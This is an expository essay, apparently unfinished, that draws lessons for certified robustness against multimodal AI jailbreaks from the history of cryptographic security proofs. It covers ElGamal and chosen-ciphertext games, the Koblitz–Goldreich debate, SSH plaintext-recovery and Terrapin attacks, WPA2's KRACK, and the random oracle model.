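# Proven defences and attackers outside the threat model: lessons from cryptography for certified protection against multimodal jailbreaks

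## What a security proof says and what it leaves out

In cryptography, a security proof is a mathematical argument that anyone who breaks a system could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard, such as factoring a very large number. Such proofs became central to the field in the late 1990s. Attackers have still broken systems that had them, in several cases even though the mathematics contained no mistake.

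A security proof covers an attacker described in advance. The threat model is the written description of what that attacker can do, see and want. A real attacker can "just step outside" it, as Gruss writes in *Every Threat Model is Wrong*.

The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Developers train AI models to refuse some requests, and often add a safety filter, a separate classifier that labels inputs or outputs safe or unsafe. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that this training or filtering was meant to prevent. Many current models are multimodal, meaning they take more than one kind of input, such as text with images or audio, so a jailbreak may be in the text, in a picture or in the combination. Some researchers prove robustness certificates for such systems. A certificate is a proof, exact or with a stated confidence, that no attack within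 a defined set can change a system's output.

A certificate, like a cryptographic proof, holds against every attack method within the threat model, including methods nobody has thought of yet. It differs from a cryptographic proof in that it covers only a set of inputs near one given input and rests on no hardness assumption. Some certificates carry a small chance of error, such as those from randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, but these need no hardness assumption either.

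### Five items in a security claim

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide a security claim into a description of the protocol, a definition of the adversary, a set of assumptions and the proof that connects them. The definition of the adversary has three parts: what the attacker can do, what the attacker can observe, and what counts as a break. It helps to separate them because attackers have exploited each one. Together with the system covered and the assumptions needed, they make five items to look for in any security claim. A proof connects these items, but it cannot show that any of them matches the world.

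For example, the standard definition of security for encryption is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA). An attacker who picks two messages and receives an encryption of one of them should be unable to tell which one it is. Shoup's *Sequences of Games* (2004) presents this as a game between the attacker and a "challenger", who stands in for the honest users. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt, and the game runs as follows.

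1. The challenger generates a public key and a secret key, and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger picks b = 0 or b = 1 by a fair coin flip, encrypts the corresponding message and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses b.

A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's score, the advantage, is the distance from one half:

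advantage = |Pr[guess correct] − 1/2|

An advantage of 0 means the attacker learned nothing, and the maximum is 1/2. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the attacker's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter (roughly, the length of the key), and "negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. The attack is called "chosen plaintext" because the attacker can encrypt any message with the public key. In the secret-key version, the challenger encrypts messages on request.

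The definition is strict enough to rule out any scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext, because the attacker can encrypt m₀ and compare the result with the challenge ciphertext.

Shoup proves that ElGamal encryption meets the definition. The scheme works in a group of prime order with a generator γ. The secret key is a random exponent x, and the public key is α = γˣ. To encrypt a message m, the sender draws a random y and sends the pair (γʸ, αʸ·m), where αʸ = γˣʸ masks the message.

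The proof compares two games. Game 0 is the one above. In Game 1 the challenger replaces the mask γˣʸ with γᶻ, where z is random and unrelated to x and y. A random mask hides the message completely, so in Game 1 every attacker is right with probability exactly 1/2. An attacker who did noticeably better in Game 0 would give us a way to tell γˣʸ from γᶻ when we know only γˣ and γʸ. The decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption is that no efficient algorithm can do this. So the attacker's advantage against ElGamal equals the advantage of some efficient algorithm against the DDH problem, which is negligible if the assumption is true.

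| Item | In the ElGamal claim |
|---|---|
| System | Three algorithms: key generation, encryption, decryption |
| What the attacker can do | Run any efficient computation, encrypt at will, choose the two messages |
| What the attacker can observe | The public key and one ciphertext |
| What counts as a break | Guessing b noticeably better than a coin flip |
| Assumptions | The DDH problem is hard in the chosen group |

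ElGamal fails completely if we change one row so that the attacker can also submit ciphertexts and read their decryptions, as might happen with a server that reacts to whatever arrives. The attacker takes the challenge ciphertext (β, ζ), multiplies the second part by some group element t other than 1, and submits (β, t·ζ). The request is allowed because this is a different ciphertext. It decrypts to t·m, and dividing by t gives the message. Shoup's proof is still correct, because it covers only an attacker who never sees a decryption.

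Cryptographers call this stronger setting a chosen-ciphertext attack, and Toorani (2016), in *Security Protocols in a Nutshell*, defines two grades of it. Under IND-CCA1, the attacker may request decryptions only before receiving the challenge ciphertext. Under IND-CCA2, the attacker may continue afterwards and choose requests based on the challenge, but may not request the decryption of the challenge itself. A scheme secure under IND-CCA2 is also secure in the two weaker games. Even under IND-CCA2, however, the attacker's requests return only decryptions, and not, for example, how long each one took.

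### Four ways for a proved system to fail

The simplest possibility is that the proof is wrong. Koblitz and Menezes list ten flawed proofs for protocols of practical importance, seven of them from the proceedings of the prestigious Crypto and Eurocrypt conferences. One was for OAEP, a padding method for public-key encryption, and stood for seven years before Shoup found a gap in it. Researchers can sometimes repair such a proof, but for OCB2, an encryption scheme from 2004 that became an international standard in 2009, they instead found practical attacks in 2018.

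An assumption may also turn out to be false. Koblitz and Menezes point out in *Intractable Problems in Cryptography* that an unconditional proof of security for public-key cryptography would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question, so public-key cryptography has to rely on assumptions. Some have been studied for decades, while others are new and were designed for a single scheme. The retrospective describes an encryption scheme whose security rested on a new problem about systems of quadratic equations. Its designers claimed at least 80 bits of security, meaning that an attack would take about 2⁸⁰ operations. Albrecht and colleagues recovered the private key in 5 minutes for one set of parameters and in 30 minutes for another. The theorem "if this problem is hard, the scheme is secure" was still true, but it was worthless because the problem was not hard for those parameters.

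In other cases the proof and the assumption both hold, but the parameters make the bound meaningless. In the notation of Damgård's *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, a proof converts an attack that takes time T into a solution of the hard problem that takes time f(T). The proof is tight and the guarantee is strong if f(T) is close to T, but when f(T) is enormous, there might be a quick attack even though the problem is hard.

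Lattice-based encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, relies on a theorem of this type. For one reasonable choice of parameters, Koblitz and Menezes report a gap of 2⁵⁰⁴, so large that the theorem rules out no attack of practical concern. Lattice schemes may well be strong, but at those parameters the theorem gives no reason to think so. In an older case, some authors took a theorem about a random-bit generator based on factoring to justify extracting 9 bits per step with a 768-bit modulus. When Koblitz and Menezes applied the best concrete bounds to those numbers, one of them guaranteed security only against adversaries with a huge negative running time, which no real adversary can have.

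That leaves attackers who act outside the model. They can succeed even when the proof is correct, the assumption holds and the parameters are generous. The standard definition of a secure digital signature dates from 1984 and requires, roughly, that nobody can forge a signature on a new message. Koblitz and Menezes describe a hypothetical online lottery in which players sign their chosen numbers, and a winner collects the prize by producing the public key that verifies the winning signature. A cheat can win without forging a signature by constructing a new key pair under which the real winner's signature also verifies. Some, but not all, signature schemes that satisfy the 1984 definition permit this attack.

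In 2015 the weakness in the imaginary lottery was also found in a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, the most popular issuer of the certificates that identify websites. It would have let an attacker obtain a valid certificate for any site, but the developers patched the protocol before deploying it. The security definition had not counted this kind of attack as a break. In the case of SSH, the protocol for remote login, the gap was in the definition of what the attacker could do, which left out delivering a message in pieces.

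Attacks from outside the model are the main subject here, but real cases often mix causes, and different accounts can classify the same attack differently. A method for checking a batch of RSA signatures together came with a proof that assumed, without saying so, that all the messages in the batch were different. The security definition had no such requirement, and an attacker could use repeated messages to slip an unsigned one into the batch. The published proof was therefore wrong. Adding the requirement to the definition makes the proof correct and puts the same attack outside the model. Narrowing a definition this way can save a theorem, but it doesn't make users any safer, and Bellare, Nanprempre and Neven objected that such restrictions make schemes error-prone in use.

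### The dispute over provable security

Cryptographers have argued publicly about how much such proofs are worth. Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, contended that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and "frequently leads to papers that are confusing and misleading". Their criticism was hard to ignore, partly because Koblitz is one of the two independent inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography (Lipton, 2010, *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*).

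Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, a reply to an early online version of the article, called its claims "utterly wrong". According to a later letter, Goldreich had wanted the journal to publish the article only as a position paper. The authors would not change the title to say so, so the editor-in-chief wrote a special preface instead. When Koblitz repeated the criticism for a wider mathematical audience in 2007, Boaz Barak, Jonathan Katz and Hugo Krawczyk also sent letters. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007), a blog post defending the field, includes a guide to them. Aaronson (2007), in *My take on the Koblitz affair*, recommended Damgård's paper to anyone who wanted to understand the substance, and it is still a good place to start.

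Koblitz and Menezes object partly to the word "proof" and would rather say "argument". Most people take a proof to be certain and too technical to question, so practitioners may stop looking for weaknesses once they hear that one exists. Koblitz and Menezes also think that pursuing proofs can damage designs. When Krawczyk designed a variant of the key-agreement protocol MQV, he left out a check on public keys because the proof did not seem to need it. MQV's designers had included that check to stop a known attack. The proof turned out to have flaws, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to that attack.

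Goldreich's case for proofs starts from the fact that the attacker acts after the design is final. The attacker will try whatever the designer failed to imagine, so the designer's intuition is a poor guide. Goldreich thinks the only assumptions a designer can justify about an attacker are limits on computing power. When a proved system breaks, Goldreich blames the definition of security. For example, suppose we define secure encryption to mean only that nobody can work out the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets that definition, and the proof that it does so is valid.

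Damgård also defends proofs on practical grounds. Bleichenbacher broke PKCS#1, an older standard for RSA encryption, by exploiting the decrypting machine's error messages, without solving the RSA problem. Damgård argues that even a very loose proof relating the standard to RSA would have ruled out such a shortcut, and that design errors usually allow shortcuts of this kind. That seems right, but as the ElGamal example shows, the proof would have had to allow for an attacker who learns something from decryptions.

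Critics and defenders of security proofs disagree less than their tone suggests. Among the critics, Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs impose discipline and rule out whole classes of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. Among the defenders, Goldreich also finds the phrase "provable security" inappropriate, and Damgård gives four reasons why it misleads. The last is that "a protocol may well be secure in one model and not in another".

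They still disagree about how far better definitions can help. In *Another Look at Security Definitions*, Koblitz and Menezes (2011) examined several accepted definitions and found that even the elegant ones "fail to take into account many types of attacks". Goldreich would presumably answer that cryptographers should write better ones, and they often have. But no theorem can certify that a definition is complete, and Goldreich concedes in his own essay that whether a discipline's basic models are suitable is a matter of intuition. Judging by the record so far, Goldreich seems right about the source of many of the failures, though Koblitz and Menezes also seem right that more will follow.

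## SSH: an attacker who delivers messages in pieces

SSH (Secure Shell) is a good example of how proofs and attacks have followed each other, because cryptographers have been publishing both since 2002. Administrators use SSH to move files and to log in to remote machines, often with full control of them. More than 15 million servers on the open internet accept SSH connections. Tatu Ylonen developed it in 1995 to replace telnet and similar programs, which sent everything unencrypted, including passwords.

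### What a packet contains

An SSH connection starts with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on secret keys. SSH's Binary Packet Protocol puts each message into a packet, which it leaves unencrypted during most of the handshake and encrypts afterwards. In the original design, the sender prepares an encrypted packet as follows.

1. The sender puts a 4-byte length field and a 1-byte padding-length field in front of the message, and adds 4 to 255 bytes of random padding so that the packet fills a whole number of cipher blocks.
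2. The sender uses a secret key to compute an integrity tag, called a message authentication code (MAC), over the packet and a sequence number. Both sides count packets for themselves, so the sequence number never travels over the network.
3. The sender encrypts the packet, including the length field, and appends the tag.

The receiver recomputes the tag and closes the connection if the result doesn't match the tag it received. This catches changed packets, and because of the sequence number it should also catch missing, repeated or reordered ones.

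The designers encrypted the length field to make it harder for an eavesdropper to see where packets begin and end. But the receiver can check the tag only when the whole packet has arrived, and it has to decrypt the length to tell when that is. The software therefore has to act on the length before verifying it.

The encryption mode matters too. A block cipher F encrypts blocks of fixed size, 16 bytes in the case of AES, and a mode is a way to apply it to longer messages. The SSH standard required cipher block chaining (CBC), which combines each plaintext block pᵢ with the previous ciphertext block:

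cᵢ = F(pᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁), and therefore pᵢ = F⁻¹(cᵢ) ⊕ cᵢ₋₁

Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The value F⁻¹(cᵢ) is the same wherever the block cᵢ appears in the connection. So, since the ciphertext is visible on the network, anyone who learns some bits of the block's decryption in one position can work out the corresponding bits in another.

### A proof for whole ciphertexts

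Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, found that the standard design failed a strict definition of security, because an attacker with enough control over the network could tell which of two chosen messages SSH had encrypted. They proposed several small changes and proved that the changed versions resist chosen-ciphertext attacks. One version kept CBC but started every packet from a fresh random value. Another switched to counter mode, in which the cipher encrypts a running counter to produce random-looking bits that the sender combines with the message.

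Their model was more realistic than the usual chosen-ciphertext game because it included the sequence number and SSH's practice of closing the connection after an error. In the game, the attacker submits a complete ciphertext and gets back either a result or a single error symbol. After the first error, every further request fails.

In a draft internet standard, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) told SSH implementers that, with the new modes, the symmetric encryption part of their application would "provably resist" chosen-ciphertext and several other attacks.

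### Acting on an unchecked length

Four years later, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson recovered parts of encrypted messages from OpenSSH. OpenSSH and its derivatives made up more than 80% of the SSH implementations on the internet. The attacker can capture ciphertext and insert data into the connection, but does not need to know or choose any message.

SSH runs over TCP, which lets a sender deliver data in pieces of any size. If a captured ciphertext block arrives where the server expects a new packet, the server decrypts it and reads the first four bytes as a length. The server's next action depends on that number, and the attacker can observe it. Because of the CBC equation, whatever the attacker learns about the number also reveals bits of the original message.

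OpenSSH rejected lengths above 2¹⁸ bytes. A random 32-bit length passes this check with probability about 2⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 16,384, because its first 14 bits must be zero. When it passes, the attacker learns 14 bits of the message. Guessing 14 bits would succeed equally often, but the attacker would not know when a guess was right, whereas here the server's reaction confirms it. With probability about 2⁻¹⁸, or 1 in 262,144, the length passes both this check and another, and the server waits for the rest of the packet. The attacker can then work out all 32 bits of the length, and therefore 32 bits of the message, from the amount of data the server accepts before it rejects the tag.

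The attack was fairly weak in practice. Nearly every failed attempt closes the connection, so the attacker needs a client that keeps reconnecting and a secret, such as a password, that appears in the same position in many connections. On an unmodified server, Albrecht and colleagues saw several 14-bit recoveries but no 32-bit recovery in the time they had. The 32-bit attack worked reliably only after they changed the server so that random lengths passed the first check more often.

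Bellare and colleagues had proved that the CBC variant with random starting values was secure, but it would have been at least as vulnerable if OpenSSH had added it in the natural way. An attacker could even tell with certainty which of two chosen messages had been encrypted, which the theorem seemed to rule out.

Albrecht and colleagues explain that the earlier model did not account for decrypted data determining "the amount of data needed to complete the decryption process". The packet length field "does not appear at all in the model". The model also had only one error symbol, while OpenSSH reacted differently to different errors. The theorem still held for an attacker who delivers whole ciphertexts, but a real attacker can deliver them in pieces.

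Some obvious repairs would not have helped. The attack that distinguishes two messages still works if the software combines its two length checks and reports their failures identically. Removing the length checks would have raised the success probability of the plaintext recovery attack to 1. Computing the tag over the ciphertext is known to be secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks in general, but SSH would have remained vulnerable as long as the length stayed encrypted.

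Cryptographers had studied attackers who send ciphertext block by block since 2002, the year of the original proof, but by 2009 none of that work had considered what errors during decryption might reveal. The ideas needed for a better model were therefore available in 2002, but nobody had combined them.

The other three variants from 2002, including counter mode, resisted the attack. In counter mode, the decryption of a block depends on its position, so moving a block elsewhere reveals nothing useful. Albrecht and colleagues cautioned that resisting their attack does not prove a variant secure.

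### Models that include the pieces

Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, gave a security proof for counter mode. In their game, the attacker can send any number of bytes at a time. The decryption procedure collects them in a buffer, reads the length once the first block is complete, and waits until enough data have arrived. It can return a different error for a bad length, a bad tag or a badly formed packet.

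They proved the following bound, where each "Adv" is an attacker's advantage:

Adv(SSH in counter mode) ≤ 2·Adv(forging a tag) + 2·Adv(telling the cipher from a random function) + 4·Adv(telling the tag function from a random function)

The bound holds for up to 2³² encrypted packets and as many decryption attempts. Its factors are small, so the security of SSH in this game is close to that of its components. To prove this, Paterson and Watson had to build OpenSSH's length checks into the model, and they list as a drawback that their results are specific to OpenSSH. A model detailed enough to include the weaknesses of one piece of real software may not fit others.

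Many SSH programs moved to counter mode after the 2009 attack, but CBC remained available. OpenSSH 5.2 patched CBC so that, after any error, the server keeps reading data up to a fixed maximum before closing the connection. An attacker should then learn nothing from how much data the server accepts.

In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016), Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues found that the patch, which no proof had covered, still let an attacker tell some errors from others by timing the server. The patched server computed one tag over the data after some errors and two after others. In a test on a single machine, it took about 880 microseconds to close the connection in one case and 1,500 in the other. An attacker who can measure the difference learns 18 bits of a message with probability about 2⁻¹⁹.

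OpenSSH fixed the timing problem in version 7.3 by evening out the work, but *Cryptographic Security of SSH Encryption Schemes* (Hansen, 2020) describes two more attacks on the patched mode. One exploited a bug in versions 5.2 to 7.4, and the other applied from version 7.3 onwards. Following the 2016 advice to stop using CBC in SSH looks better than adding another patch.

For newer modes, the 2016 work did produce proofs. It started from a general model of fragmented delivery that Boldyreva and colleagues had published in 2012. The definition of confidentiality in that model turned out to allow a trivial attack on any scheme whatsoever, so no scheme could have met it. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues repaired the definition, added one for integrity, and proved that three modes meet both:

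- Encrypt-then-MAC sends the length unencrypted and computes the tag over the ciphertext.
- AES-GCM also sends the length unencrypted and has a built-in integrity tag.
- ChaCha20-Poly1305 encrypts the length with a separate key, so that the server's reaction to a length reveals nothing about the message.

To write these proofs, they first had to work out what OpenSSH did from its code. They noticed that its version of encrypt-then-MAC computed the tag before decrypting but compared it with the received tag only after decrypting. Nobody knew of an attack that used this, but a later change to the software could easily have made one possible. They proved a corrected version secure, and OpenSSH adopted it.

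They also scanned the internet in late 2015 and found about 17 million SSH servers. Roughly 6% were still vulnerable to the 2009 attack or a variant of it, more than six years after a safer mode had become available. The vulnerable servers comprised 130,980 running OpenSSH and 886,449 running Dropbear, a smaller program popular on embedded devices.

### Terrapin and the message count

*Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) shows how to break two of the three modes that had received security proofs in 2016. The attacker interferes with the connection before encryption begins.

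SSH's sequence numbers start at zero when the connection opens, count the unencrypted handshake packets, and are not reset when encryption starts. The server's signature does not cover some handshake messages, including ones that the standard requires every implementation to ignore. An attacker between the two sides can therefore add such messages, which raises the receiver's count, and then remove the same number of encrypted packets from the start of the protected channel. The counts then agree again, so neither side notices the loss.

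The attacker cannot read messages this way, and deleting most of the early ones only stalls the connection. But SSH programs often begin with an optional message that lists the security features they support. Deleting it can leave the connection with weaker signature algorithms for login, or without a protection against keystroke timing attacks that OpenSSH had just introduced. In AsyncSSH, a Python library with flaws of its own, the attack could log a victim into an account the attacker controlled.

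The damage depends on the mode. With ChaCha20-Poly1305, the deletion always succeeds if the attacker knows the packet's length. With encrypt-then-MAC, the tag still verifies, but the next packet decrypts to nonsense, which may end the connection. In tests on encrypt-then-MAC with CBC, the success rate ranged from 0.03% to 84%, depending on the software and attack variant. AES-GCM was unaffected, as were CBC and counter mode in the original design, where the tag covers the plaintext.

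Bäumer and colleagues traced the failure of the proofs to an assumption that both counters start at zero when the encrypted channel opens. The assumption was not visible in the 2016 paper, which left out the detailed pseudocode that Hansen later wrote out, but it was already in the 2002 proof. A different starting value would have done no harm if both sides shared it, but an attacker could make the two values differ, and a model that begins when encryption begins cannot represent this.

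In 2015, Cédric Fournet and colleagues had already described a theoretical attack of the same kind on a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects websites. The designers then changed the draft so that its counters return to zero when new keys take effect, but SSH's counters still did not reset. When Bäumer and colleagues scanned 15.2 million SSH servers in October 2023, 71.6% supported an affected mode and 63.2% listed one as their first choice.

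OpenSSH responded with a change called "strict kex" (strict key exchange), which other vendors also adopted. It resets the counters when encryption starts and closes the connection if an unexpected message arrives during the first handshake. It works only if both sides support it.

The attack left open whether the "unaffected" modes were secure or resisted only this attack. *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann, September 2026) answers this with a game in which the attacker can set the sequence numbers on both sides before the first encrypted packet. The attacker wins if the receiver accepts a forged or out-of-order message. The paper analyses eight schemes against attackers who see only ciphertext, who also know the messages, or who choose the messages.

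| Scheme | Sees ciphertext only | Knows messages | Chooses messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| Original design with CBC | Secure | Secure | Broken |
| Original design with counter mode | Secure | Broken | Broken |
| Original design with a stream cipher | Secure, but unproved for RC4 | Broken | Broken |
| Encrypt-then-MAC with CBC, counter mode or a stream cipher (three schemes) | Broken | Broken | Broken |
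| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Terrapin itself needs only ciphertext. An attacker with only ciphertext can break four of the eight schemes if an implementation has the flaw, and a fifth depends on RC4, an old stream cipher whose output has known biases. SSH has deprecated RC4, though some systems may still use it.

"Broken" has a formal meaning here. The chosen-message attack on CBC succeeds with probability about 2⁻⁷², which is no practical threat, and the known-message attack on counter mode succeeds with probability 2⁻³². "Secure" refers only to the integrity of the channel, so the original design with CBC counts as secure against Terrapin even though the 2009 attack broke it. Schwenk and colleagues left out confidentiality because including it would have made the result about Terrapin less clear.

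### What the proofs achieved

| Claim or proof | What it allowed the attacker | What a real attacker did | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002: modified SSH modes | Submit whole ciphertexts and see one kind of error | 2009: delivered pieces and watched how the server reacted to a decrypted length | 2010: a model with a buffer, a length field and three kinds of error |
| 2009: patched CBC, without a proof | Count the bytes accepted before the connection closed | 2016: measured the time instead | Advice to abandon CBC, and further patches |
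| 2016: three newer modes | Deliver any pieces, on a channel whose counters both start at zero | 2023: changed a counter during the handshake and deleted packets | 2026: a model in which the attacker sets the counters |

AES-GCM has the best record, though partly through luck. It resisted the 2009 and 2023 attacks, and it has proofs in both the 2016 and the 2026 models. Its designers replaced the sequence number with a separate counter because they believed the two would always differ by a constant and the change would not matter. Schwenk and colleagues point out that an implementation that calculated this counter from the sequence number would also be vulnerable.

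Counter mode in the original design also survived both attacks in practice, but ChaCha20-Poly1305 did not. Its designers had encrypted the length separately because of the 2009 attack, and the 2016 proof showed that this protected against fragmented delivery, but it gave no protection against an attacker who tampered with the count.

Each new model added the last attacker's method, so in that sense the theorists were catching up. But the 2010 theorem covers every way of splitting the data, which a patch against one known attack cannot do. Patches to CBC led to one new attack after another, none of which worked against counter mode. The proof work had a clearer benefit in OpenSSH, where the people writing the proof found the late tag check before any attacker had a use for it.

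The 2026 model added less to users' security, since strict kex had been available for almost three years. It mainly showed which modes had been safe for a reason. Strict kex is an unusual repair because it changed the protocol to fit the old model. Where both sides use it, the counters start at zero and the 2016 theorems describe the real channel again.

Goldreich's view that failures of proved systems are failures of definition fits this history well, but better definitions arrived only after someone had published an attack. They might have come sooner if someone had compared the models with the SSH standard line by line. The models omitted two points in the 2006 standard, which warned that processing the encrypted length "requires special care" and required every implementation to accept and ignore certain messages at any time.

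## Proofs about one component alone or an idealised component

Cryptographers usually prove things about one part of a protocol at a time, because a proof about the whole is much harder to write. This leaves a gap if the proof for one part depends on a condition that another part can break. WPA2, the protocol that secures most Wi-Fi networks, had such a gap for 14 years.

### Two proofs for Wi-Fi

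When a laptop joins a WPA2 network, it already shares a secret with the access point (usually a router). On a home network, the secret comes from the password. The two devices turn it into a fresh session key with four messages, the four-way handshake:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The laptop picks its own random number and sends it. It computes the session key from the shared secret, both random numbers and the hardware addresses of the two devices.
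3. The access point computes the same key and sends a confirmation, together with a group key that all devices on the network use for broadcasts.
4. The laptop acknowledges this and installs the session key, which means that it starts encrypting with it. The access point does the same when the acknowledgement arrives.

From then on an encryption protocol, most often CCMP, protects the data. CCMP uses AES in counter mode, which hides each message with a keystream, a series of random-looking bits that depends on the session key and a packet number. The packet number starts at 0 when a device installs the key and goes up by one with every packet.

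The packet number must never repeat under the same key. If a device encrypts two messages p and p′ with the same key and packet number, it uses the same keystream k for both:

c = p ⊕ k and c′ = p′ ⊕ k, so c ⊕ c′ = p ⊕ p′

The keystream cancels out, and an eavesdropper who knows or can guess one message can work out the other. Cryptographers use the term "nonce" for a number that must be used only once.

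Both the handshake and the encryption had proofs. In *On the Security of CTR + CBC-MAC*, Jonsson analysed CCM, the encryption mode behind CCMP, and derived concrete bounds on its privacy and authenticity from the security of the block cipher. The bounds apply as long as no nonce repeats. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) used a formal logic to prove that the handshake keeps the session key secret and that each side is talking to the other, even if an attacker alters or replays messages.

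### Reinstalling a key

Radio messages sometimes get lost, so the access point sends message 3 again if it receives no acknowledgement. The standard required the laptop to accept the repeated message even after finishing the handshake. The laptop then reinstalled the same key, which reset the packet number to 0.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could cause this deliberately. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* describes the method, known as KRACK. The attacker must be between the two devices, but never learns the password or the session key. The attacker holds back the laptop's acknowledgement, lets the laptop send some encrypted data and then lets the repeated message 3 through, so the laptop encrypts its next data with packet numbers it has already used.

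With CCMP, the attacker can decrypt and replay packets but not forge them, which is still enough to hijack a connection and insert malicious content into an unencrypted website. With GCMP, a newer encryption protocol, the attacker can also forge packets in both directions. The attack was worse on Linux and Android 6, where a common Wi-Fi program installed a key of all zeros, apparently because the standard suggested clearing the key from memory after use. The attack on the four-way handshake failed against Windows and iOS 10 because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message, but a related attack on the group key worked against them.

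| | Handshake proof | CCM proof |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The session key stays secret, and each side has confirmed who the other is | Messages stay private, and the receiver rejects forgeries |
| Condition | The attacker does not know the shared secret | The key is secret, and no packet number repeats under it |
| During KRACK | The guarantee still holds | The condition fails |

Vanhoef points out that the attacks "do not violate the formal security proofs" of the handshake, because those proofs do not model when a device should install the key. The attacks don't contradict the CCM proof either, since it gives no guarantee once a nonce repeats. The two results can be combined only if nothing in the handshake can make a packet number repeat, which nobody had proved and which turned out to be false.

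*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) found that the handshake proof also made three simplifications, any one of which was enough to hide KRACK. The proof did not consider the properties of the encryption, it included only one of the counters, the group key's, and it treated each protocol as a straight line of messages, without the loops that let a device return to an earlier step. It also stated that the group key's counter only ever increases, which is untrue of devices that follow the standard. KRACK left the main results about secrecy and identity intact, but those results applied to a simpler protocol than the one in the standard.

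### A model that includes installation

The IEEE, which publishes the Wi-Fi standard, responded with an official countermeasure. A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, bypassed it using a power-saving sleep mode. A device that wakes from this mode receives the current group key in a different kind of message from the usual one. An attacker could combine the two kinds to make a device install a new group key and then reinstall an older one. They also found the same weakness in two more handshakes, and a version of the original attack that did not depend on difficult timing. They concluded that preventing reinstallation was "harder than expected" and called for a formal model of the standard.

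Cremers and colleagues built a model in Tamarin, a program that searches for either a proof of a security property or an attack that breaks it. The attacker in their model controls the whole network. The model covers the four-way handshake, the distribution of group keys and sleep mode, and it allows any number of devices and simultaneous connections.

Models of this type traditionally treat encryption as perfect, so a repeated nonce does no harm in them. Cremers and colleagues added a rule that gives the attacker the key as soon as two different messages are encrypted with the same key and nonce. A real attacker usually gains less, so the rule makes their proofs stronger.

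Without any patches, the model reproduces KRACK. Cremers and colleagues proved that, with two patches suggested by Vanhoef and Piessens, the session and group keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. The first patch forbids a device from resetting the counter of a key it currently has installed. The second makes the device delete the group key before going to sleep.

The proof has about 70 lemmas, and checking it took around two hours on an eight-core machine. Nearly all of that time went on two lemmas stating that the devices never reuse a nonce when encrypting. Earlier attempts to verify WPA2 had ignored nonce reuse.

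Cremers and colleagues did not settle whether an attacker can still make a device reinstall a group key and accept old broadcasts again. They also left out side channels (information that leaks from how a computation runs) and mistakes in individual products. In one such mistake, Kr00k, Wi-Fi chips kept sending data after a device had disconnected.

Checking the handshake against the standard's own list of security properties would not have exposed the problem. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties*, which also used Tamarin, found that models vulnerable to KRACK violated none of those properties.

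### Hash functions as random oracles

A careful designer can meet the condition in the CCM proof, but many other proofs treat a hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. Many protocols need one whose output nobody can predict or steer, but it is difficult to prove much about a real hash function such as SHA. Cryptographers using the random oracle model therefore replace the hash function with an imaginary black box that everyone, including the attacker, can query. The box answers each new input with a random string and gives the same answer whenever that input is repeated. After the proof, the designers replace the box with a real hash function. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, who set out this method explicitly, warned that such a proof does not guarantee the security of the finished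 system.

An attacker can only query a random oracle, but the real hash function that replaces it is a short public program, which an attacker can study and even use as an input to itself. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, used this last possibility to prove that some signature and encryption schemes are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with every real hash function.

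Their construction starts with a family of hash functions. Each function fₛ has a short description s, which the users pick at random when they set up the system and then make public. Now consider the pairs (s, fₛ(s)), which consist of a function's description and the output of that function on its own description. Canetti and colleagues take a secure signature scheme and change how it signs a message m:

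1. The signer queries the oracle on m and receives the answer O(m).
2. If (m, O(m)) is one of these pairs, the signer outputs the secret key.
3. Otherwise the signer signs m in the normal way.

With a random oracle, the second step almost never reveals the key. For any message, at most one answer completes a pair, so a random ℓ-bit answer does so with probability at most 2^−ℓ. When the real function fₛ replaces the oracle, the attacker can ask for a signature on the message s. The answer is then fₛ(s), which always completes the pair, so the signer reveals the secret key.

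So far the designers could avoid the failure by choosing a different function family. Canetti and colleagues rule this out by letting the attacker also specify the family in the message, so that one scheme fails with every family. The signer would then have to run whatever function the attacker specified, which might take too long. The attacker therefore supplies a short proof of the function's output, which the signer can check quickly.

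Nobody would design a signature scheme that sometimes reveals its key. Canetti and colleagues call their schemes "unnatural" and make no claim about schemes in use. But their theorem shows that a scheme with a proof in the random oracle model can still have a structural flaw, whereas many cryptographers had believed that any successful attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function. The same technique can add such a flaw to practically any scheme.

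Canetti and colleagues disagreed about what to conclude from their result, so they printed three separate conclusions. Canetti called the model a bad abstraction, partly because it loses the main benefit of a security proof, the link to a hard problem. Someone might break a scheme with such a proof without solving that problem.

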